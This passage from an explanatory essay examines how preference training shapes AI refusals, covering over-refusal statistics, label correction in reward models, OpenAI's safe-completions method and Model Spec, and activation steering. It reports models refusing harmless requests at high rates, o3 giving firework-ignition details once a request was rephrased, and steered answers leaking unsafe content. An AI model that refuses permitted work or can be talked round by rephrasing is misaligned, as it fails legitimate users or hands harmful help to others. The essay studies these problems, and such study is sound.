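Optimization then turns a small majority preference into a strong tendency, as it does with length. If the reference model refuses half the time and β is 0.1, the optimal policy refuses 87% of the time when a tenth of the comparisons come from Chatbot Arena and 15% of the time when half of them do, although judges' overall preference for refusals falls only from about 55% to 46%. These numbers are only an illustration, because the two win rates come from different requests and, in practice, a reward model could partly distinguish the datasets by the style of the requests.

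### Correcting the labels

Movva and colleagues also tested whether correcting a small number of votes would make a reward model safer. They trained a reward model based on Llama-3.2-3B on the Chatbot Arena data, then found the pairs in which one answer most clearly refused and the other was unsafe. In up to 1,000 of these pairs, they swapped the preferred and rejected answers and retrained the model.

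RewardBench 2 tests whether a reward model gives the best answer the highest score. On its safety questions, where chance accuracy is 25%, the original reward model scored 8.9%, so it had learned to prefer unsafe answers. After 1,000 swaps, it scored 46.2%. Its accuracy on the other parts of the test, including maths and instruction-following, did not change significantly.

The experiment tested only a reward model. It is good evidence that a limited set of votes taught the reward model to prefer unsafe answers, but it doesn't show how a chat model trained on the corrected reward would behave. Such a model might refuse harmful requests more often, but it might also refuse harmless requests that look similar. The corrected reward model was still wrong on more than half of the safety questions.

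Unsafe votes can also influence developers through public rankings. When the researchers made the same correction to Chatbot Arena's ratings, 16 of 30 models moved by at least 50 points. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 112 points and overtook Gemini 1.5 Pro. On this scale, a 112-point lead means winning about 66% of comparisons. A developer that wants to rank highly on the uncorrected votes has a reason to make its models refuse less often, even when a refusal is right.

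### Refusing harmless requests

Over-refusal means declining a request that a model could have answered safely. For example, someone descaling a kettle might ask which cleaning products they must never mix with vinegar. The question mentions dangerous chemicals, but refusing to answer would make an accident more likely. Measured rates of over-refusal in recent models range from almost none to nearly every request.

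Developers' own tests usually find that models refuse very few harmless requests. Anthropic's *Claude 4.1 System Card* reports that Claude Opus 4.1 refused 0.08% of them and Opus 4 refused 0.05%, a difference well within the margin of error. The newer model was also safer, giving harmless responses to 98.76% of harmful requests, compared with 97.27% for Opus 4. *Claude Opus 4.5 model card alignment and safety*, a commentary on Anthropic's published results, reports that Opus 4.5 refused 0.23% of harmless requests, mainly those about chemical weapons, cybersecurity and human trafficking.

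Refusal rates are much higher in tests limited to sensitive subjects. In *RefusalBench* (2026), which tested biological research prompts, Claude Opus 4.7 refused 91.7% of the harmless ones and Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 41.7%. Each figure is based on 60 responses to only 12 prompts, so one unusual prompt could change it by about eight points. The project's leaderboard gives a lower figure for Sonnet 4.6, and also includes borderline prompts and dual-use ones, which involve research that could serve both legitimate and harmful purposes.

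| Model | Harmless | Borderline | Dual-use |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5 | 0% | 0% | 9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4% | 3% | 17% |
| Grok 4.20 | 3% | 54% | 82% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 32% | 91% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 33% | 91% | 100% |

The two Claude models refused most dual-use prompts and many harmless ones, but Grok 4.20 refused 82% of dual-use prompts and only 3% of harmless ones. Refusal is therefore more than a single tendency that developers can turn up or down, so the conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness comes partly from models failing to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. Bai and colleagues also found this when larger reward models coped better with mixed data.

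The trade-off between refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones persists. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 on coding tests related to cybersecurity, but also refused more harmless ones. *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's assessment of its own product, claims an improvement on both counts over the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

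These figures are poor evidence about human feedback, because a refusal may not come from preference training. In *RefusalBench*, changing how the researchers framed the requests raised Amazon Nova Pro's refusal rate from 0.6% to 86.7%, with no further training. Companies also put filters around their models. *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (2026) found that Claude Fable 5 refused nearly all the questions in RareBench, a test of medical diagnosis, while Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5 refused none. The service had blocked every refused RareBench request before the model wrote anything. On another medical test, in 39 of 305 refusals, the model had written substantial clinical reasoning before the service withheld it. A user would see a refusal in either case, but changing the reward model would not necessarily remove it.

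### Whether unsafe answers become more procedural

Helpfulness training could make harmful answers more detailed in two ways. It could make the model answer more harmful requests, or it could make each answer more specific. The average amount of procedural detail depends on both:

$$\text{average detail} = P(\text{model answers}) \times \text{average detail when it answers}$$

Suppose a model's unsafe answers always contain five usable steps and its refusals contain none. If training raises the share of harmful requests it answers from 20% to 60%, the average rises from one step per request to three, even though the answers contain no more steps than before.

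*Constitutional AI* reports the most relevant measurement. At various points during training, Bai and colleagues generated 256 answers to each of 64 harmful prompts that they had not used in training. A separate model, trained on workers' ratings, scored each answer's harmfulness from 0 to 4. The scores rose during training for the model trained only on helpfulness and fell for the models whose training included harmlessness. The researchers warn that the scale may be poorly calibrated because workers applied it differently.

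This is evidence that helpfulness training can make a model more harmful when nothing in the data discourages it. But the score could rise because the model is more willing to answer, gives more specific instructions or uses more offensive language. The researchers attribute a related decline in the same model's harmlessness ratings to its greater willingness to help with dangerous tasks. None of the studies discussed here separates willingness from specificity. To do so, a study would have to compare a model's answers from before and after helpfulness training, using only the harmful requests it answered both times, and have experts rate how usable the instructions were.

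The effect is plausible, since Community Alignment annotators preferred actionable steps on ordinary requests and a reward model could apply that preference to harmful ones. A model can also give too much detail even if it rarely refuses harmless requests and rarely complies with clearly harmful ones. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 5 has one of the lowest over-refusal rates of any recent model and gives harmless responses to a high proportion of harmful single-turn requests. But it also reports that in some conversations about harm reduction, meaning ways to make a risky activity less dangerous, the model's answers tend to be "lengthier and more detailed than is desirable".

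## Training models to limit detail instead of refusing

Anthropic criticized some of Claude Opus 5's harm-reduction answers for giving too much detail, not for failing to refuse. OpenAI built safe-completions, a training method it introduced with GPT-5, around this distinction. The method rewards a model for giving the most helpful answer that a safety policy allows, which is often a general answer rather than a refusal. In OpenAI's own tests, which did not count procedural steps, models trained this way were generally at least as safe as refusal-trained ones and more helpful, and their unsafe answers were less severe.

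### Why the level of detail matters

Some requests are dual-use, meaning the answer could serve harmless or harmful purposes. For example, someone who asks how to open a particular model of front-door lock without the key may be locked out, training as a locksmith or planning a burglary. Exact step-by-step instructions for that lock, including the tools, would help all three. A general explanation of how such locks work would still teach the trainee something but give the burglar very little help.

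Refusal training teaches a model to judge from the request whether to answer in full or not at all. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) sent o3, an OpenAI model trained this way, two requests for the same technical details about setting off a firework composition from a distance. The model fully answered the request that read like an engineering exercise but refused the other, which sounded slightly more suspicious, in one sentence. A user with bad intentions could therefore get the details by rephrasing the request. The paper also describes users who start with a respectable purpose, such as coursework, and then press for materials, quantities or working code.

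OpenAI's earlier policy on illicit behaviour was also all-or-nothing. The model refused any request that sought, or came too close to seeking, "advice or instructions" for wrongdoing. Under the new policy, the model's response depends on whether the answer would amount to "meaningful facilitation", which means materially lowering the barrier to a harmful act. Procedural guidance, troubleshooting, ideas for wrongdoing and the disclosure of sensitive data all count towards this. A model may therefore give a broad overview of common car theft methods, but not targeted, actionable help with stealing a car.

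### Three kinds of response

Safe-completion training begins with a supervised stage. The researchers add the relevant safety policy to a request and tell a reasoning model to consult it before answering. The model then chooses one of three kinds of response. It can give a direct answer, which fully addresses a harmless request. It can give a safe-completion, which offers general, non-operational guidance when the policy restricts the content but does not ban it. Or it can give a refusal with redirection, in which it declines the request, briefly explains why and suggests something else.

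Another model, which also has the policy, filters out unsafe answers. The researchers then fine-tune on the remaining answers and their reasoning, but remove the policy from the request, so the model being trained has to learn to apply it without seeing it. In one training example, a user asks whether they could pay for some gum and walk out of a shop with earbuds hidden in their bag. The answer declines to help, mentions the legal consequences and suggests saving up for a pair.

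The next stage is reinforcement learning. Reward models give each answer a helpfulness score $h$ and a safety score $s$, both between 0 and 1, and the training reward is their product:

$$r = h \cdot s$$

The safety score is 1 if the answer fully complies with the policy, 0 if the violation is clear or severe, and in between for borderline cases. An answer can earn a high helpfulness score directly, by doing what the user asked, or indirectly, by explaining a refusal well and offering useful alternatives. Both scores depend on the request and the final answer, not on the model's private reasoning.

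The scores below are invented, but they show how the reward would work for the request about the lock.

| Answer | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full instructions | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.18 |
| General guidance | 0.6 | 1 | 0.60 |
| Bare refusal | 0.2 | 1 | 0.20 |

General guidance earns by far the highest reward. If the question were about descaling a kettle, all three answers would have a safety score of 1, and the full instructions would earn the highest reward, 0.9. Less detail therefore earns a higher reward only where the extra detail would lower the safety score.

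It also does not reduce padding in answers to harmless requests. When every answer is safe, the reward is the helpfulness score, so any length or format bias in that score still affects training.

Even when the scores are multiplied, greater helpfulness can make up for a lower safety score. In the lock example, full instructions would earn more than general guidance if their safety score were above about 0.67. Yuan and colleagues describe the aim as strict adherence to the policy, but an answer that mildly violates the policy can earn a higher reward than one that follows it if the violating answer is much more helpful.

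A refusal with no value would earn zero, the same as the most dangerous answer. Rewarding indirect helpfulness largely avoids this problem, because a refusal that gives reasons and suggests alternatives can earn a good score. But it also encourages longer refusals.

### What OpenAI measured

Yuan and colleagues compared two pairs of models. They trained the first pair, which resembled o4-mini, a small OpenAI reasoning model, identically except for the safety training. This comparison is good evidence about the method as a whole, but it does not show how much the example answers and the reward each contributed, because both changed together. The second pair was o3 and GPT-5 Thinking, the reasoning version of GPT-5. These models differ in much more than safety training, including their architecture, training data and overall ability.

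The test used about 9,000 anonymized ChatGPT requests on sensitive subjects, two-thirds of them about illicit behaviour. Each model answered every request four times. A reasoning model sorted the requests into harmless, dual-use and malicious, judged whether each answer violated the policy, and rated the safe answers for helpfulness from 1 to 4.

In the controlled pair, safe-completion training made answers to dual-use requests safer and left safety about the same on harmless and malicious ones. Helpfulness rose slightly on harmless and dual-use requests and by more than a point on malicious ones. However, on malicious requests about illicit behaviour, the safe-completion model was slightly less safe than the refusal-trained one. Yuan and colleagues think these extra failures were probably minor. GPT-5 Thinking was safer than o3 on all three kinds of request, by 9 percentage points on dual-use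 requests and 10 on malicious ones. Its safe answers were also more helpful.

Much of the large gain in helpfulness on malicious requests comes from how the scale scores refusals. A bare refusal scores 1, a refusal with safety advice scores 2, and one with useful alternatives scores 3. Safe-completion training rewards explanations and alternatives, so it was almost certain to raise scores. The higher scores show that the model learned what the researchers intended, but someone seeking help with a crime may have no use for the advice.

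The researchers also measured how harmful the unsafe answers were. A model that was not given the policy rated their harm as negligible, low, moderate or high, based on how severe and how likely the harm would be. In both pairs, the safe-completion model's unsafe answers were less harmful. On malicious requests, the ratings shifted mainly from high to low, while on harmless and dual-use requests they shifted from moderate to low or negligible.

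Yuan and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the unsafe answers had become harder to act on. That is plausible, because leaving out quantities or the order of the steps would make harm less likely. But these ratings, like the harmfulness scores in *Constitutional AI*, do not measure how specific the instructions were.

Biology was a separate case study, because a detailed answer to an ordinary-looking research question could help someone make a biological weapon. Many of its 620 requests could have led to dangerous answers if the model had answered in full, while others only looked dangerous and were included to measure over-refusal. In the controlled pair, safety was about the same and helpfulness rose by roughly half a point. GPT-5 Thinking was considerably safer than o3, and 14.7% of its unsafe answers were moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of o3's.

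OpenAI designed the method, wrote the policy and ran the study, and models did most of the grading, so the human ratings are an important check. For each of 2,000 requests about illicit behaviour, three to five outside reviewers compared the models' answers. They rated safety by their own judgement, without seeing OpenAI's policy or the names of the models.

| Model | Answers rated safe | Chosen as more helpful |
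|---|---|---|
| Controlled pair, refusal training | 87% | 30% |
| Controlled pair, safe-completions | 90% | 53% |
| o3 | 85% | 32% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 90% | 56% |

The remaining helpfulness comparisons were ties. Safe-completion training clearly made answers more helpful in the reviewers' judgment, but improved safety only modestly. The most serious failures fell by more, as answers with the lowest safety rating were 33% less common with safe-completion training in the controlled pair and 50% less common in GPT-5 Thinking than in o3. Reviewers also tended to prefer the safe-completion models when asked which answer better balanced helping and avoiding harm.

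### Detail that legitimate users need

A general explanation still won't give a trainee locksmith the instructions needed for a particular lock. OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions*, which announced the method, says a bare refusal doesn't help someone who is really trying to fix a fireworks display. But GPT-5's answer to the fireworks request withheld the same figures that a refusal would have. It told the user to follow the regulations, get the manufacturer's data and use certified equipment, then offered to draft a checklist and a circuit template without numbers. A licensed fireworks operator probably knows most of this already.

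GPT-5 also wrote more than 150 words, including five bullet points, although the user had asked for a concise answer. The extra length and formatting added none of the requested figures. (The researchers present the answer as an example of safe-completion training, but it reads more like a refusal with redirection, so the line between the two is not sharp.)

The main helpfulness figures cover only safe answers, so they could leave out the help that legitimate users lose. Suppose two locksmiths each ask about a lock. A refusal-trained model refuses one and answers the other in full, but the grader marks the full answer as unsafe. Only the refusal counts, so the model's helpfulness score is 1. A safe-completion model gives both locksmiths general guidance and scores 3. If the full answer also counted, with its helpfulness score of 4, the refusal-trained model would average 2.5, and the gap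 would shrink from 2 points to half a point. The locksmith who got full instructions from the refusal-trained model is worse off with the safe-completion model, but the published measure would show only an improvement.

The human comparisons partly address this objection, because reviewers compared helpfulness whether or not the answers were safe. But they were judging other people's requests, and someone who doesn't need the missing figure may not notice that it is missing. The win rates also combine harmless, dual-use and malicious requests, so some of the advantage may come from polite explanations to people who should not have received help. A better test of what users lose would have locksmiths, pyrotechnicians or biologists do real work with each model and record where they got stuck.

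### Rules on detail in OpenAI's Model Spec

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the public document on how its models should behave, treats some limits on detail as fixed and others as adjustable. In the October 2025 version, the rule against helping with illicit behaviour covers "guidance, instructions, actionable steps, or improvements to user-provided plans". Neither users nor the companies that build products on OpenAI's models can override this rule. The model may still give neutral facts about the consequences of such behaviour or suggest alternatives.

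Under this rule, the user's stated purpose matters as well as the level of detail. The model should refuse to help calculate a bomb's volume for a user who says they are building one, but it should do the same school geometry for a user who simply asks for the volume of a spherical bomb. The policy behind safe-completions also tells the model to refuse even permitted general information to someone who clearly states a harmful aim. Users can therefore still change the answer by hiding their aim, but they should get only what the policy allows anyone to have, so rephrasing gains them less than it did with o3.

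The Model Spec also tells models not to ask about a user's intentions to decide whether to refuse. When the intent is unclear, the model should assume the best and help, unless another rule forbids the content. It could ask which lock the user has, but not whether they are a burglar. A burglar could lie anyway. As a result, the model usually can't tell a locksmith from a burglar, and the same limit on detail applies to both.

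General information about crime is acceptable in the right context. In one of the examples OpenAI published with the first Model Spec in 2024, a shop owner asks about common shoplifting methods, and the ideal response lists methods to watch for. The owner can use the list to protect the shop without knowing exactly how to carry out each method, so limiting the detail in this case leaves the answer almost as useful.

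In another special case, a model may translate, summarize or reformat restricted material that the user supplies, but it should not fill gaps, correct harmful instructions or refine "dangerous details". OpenAI reasons that translating text the user already has adds very little risk. But supplying a missing step could make the instructions work.

Some limits apply even to requests with no harmful purpose. In an example about a gas leak, the approved reply tells the user to consider leaving, ventilate if it is safe, and call the emergency services or the gas provider. A reply that lists more specific steps, including turning off the main valve in the basement, counts as a violation because wrong instructions could injure the user.

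This caution can leave a legitimate user without useful help. When someone on a video call asks how to use a chainsaw for the first time, the approved reply recommends professional guidance and gives no steps. The same recommendation counts as unhelpful when someone asks whether they are chopping vegetables correctly, and the approved reply points out that their grip looks loose. Some difference makes sense because a chainsaw is more dangerous than a kitchen knife, but the chainsaw reply still doesn't explain how to hold the saw.

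For ordinary requests, the level of detail is a default that users and developers can change. OpenAI's Model Spec gives the example of a request for code, which a model could answer with a long explanation or with only code that runs. OpenAI says it sets defaults for such choices to make models more predictable.

The Model Spec describes intended behaviour, and OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet follow it fully. OpenAI has revised the document since October 2025. According to its *Model Release Notes*, the August 2026 update clarified the rules on relationships with teenagers and on false premises, removed outdated guidance for models that don't reason, and added a section on being clear about a model's capabilities. The notes list no change to the rule on illicit behaviour.

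OpenAI also adjusts the length and format of answers for readability rather than safety. In May 2026, for example, it updated GPT-5.5 Instant, one of its chat models, to give "fewer overly long or bullet-heavy responses", according to an earlier entry in the *Model Release Notes*.

### Offering alternatives without further training

In *ALTSTEER*, Kwon, Lim and colleagues (2026) tried to get similar responses from a model without retraining it. They used activation steering, which changes the numbers a model computes internally as it writes. This method relies on the finding that behaviours such as refusing correspond roughly to directions in these numbers, so adding more of a behaviour's direction makes that behaviour more likely.

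To find a direction for refusal, the researchers took the model's average internal state on harmful requests it refused and subtracted the average on harmful requests it answered. To find a direction for constructive alternatives, they compared refusals that gave a reason and a safe suggestion with refusals that gave neither. They then removed any part of the constructive-alternatives direction that overlapped with the refusal direction.

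At each token $i$, the method adds both directions to the model's internal state, with strengths that change as the answer gets longer:

$$\lambda_{\text{ref}}(i) = \lambda_{\text{ref}}^{(0)}\left(1-\sqrt{i/T}\right), \qquad \lambda_{\text{alt}}(i) = \lambda_{\text{alt}}^{(0)}\left(1+\sqrt{i/T}\right)$$

$T$ is the maximum length of an answer, here 512 tokens. For Llama-3.1-8B, the refusal strength starts at 1.5 and the alternative strength at 1.0. By token 128, they are 0.75 and 1.5, so the model starts by refusing and then moves on to suggestions. The steering applies only if the model's internal state leans towards refusal after reading the request. This protects ordinary requests from being steered, and the steered Llama model's scores on general instructions and maths hardly changed.

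GPT-4o judged the answers to four sets of harmful requests. "Leaked" in the table means an answer offering an alternative also contained unsafe content.

| Model | Offered an alternative | Leaked, among these | Safe alternative, among all answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 | 24.5% | 8.6% | 22.4% |
| Llama-3.1, refusal direction only | 24.4% | 5.5% | 23.0% |
| Llama-3.1, alternative direction only | 66.6% | 24.9% | 50.0% |
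| Llama-3.1, both directions | 74.6% | 18.0% | 61.1% |
| Qwen2.5 | 89.8% | 6.1% | 84.3% |
| Qwen2.5, both directions | 90.3% | 8.0% | 83.1% |

On Llama-3.1, the method nearly tripled the share of answers with a safe alternative. But it also produced many more alternatives overall, and a larger share of them leaked, so answers with a leaking alternative rose from about 2% to 13% of all answers (the product of the first two columns). These figures leave out unsafe answers that offered no alternative, so they do not measure the total change in safety. The alternative direction leaked more often by itself, so the refusal direction did reduce the problem.

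Qwen2.5 already offered safe alternatives to most harmful requests, and steering it with ALTSTEER did not improve on this. A rival method, SafeSwitch, raised the model's share of safe alternatives to 90.5%, but also made it refuse more harmless requests that sound unsafe. Compliance with those requests fell from 96.8% to 74.4% under SafeSwitch and to 95.2% under ALTSTEER.

The experiment adds a tendency to offer alternatives but, unlike OpenAI's safe-completions training, has no reward that penalizes unsafe content in them, so it does not test OpenAI's method. It does show that getting a model to say more in response to a harmful request can let harmful content through, even when the answer begins with a refusal. Kwon and colleagues measured whether such content appeared but not how specific it was, so some leaks may have been general remarks and others usable instructions.
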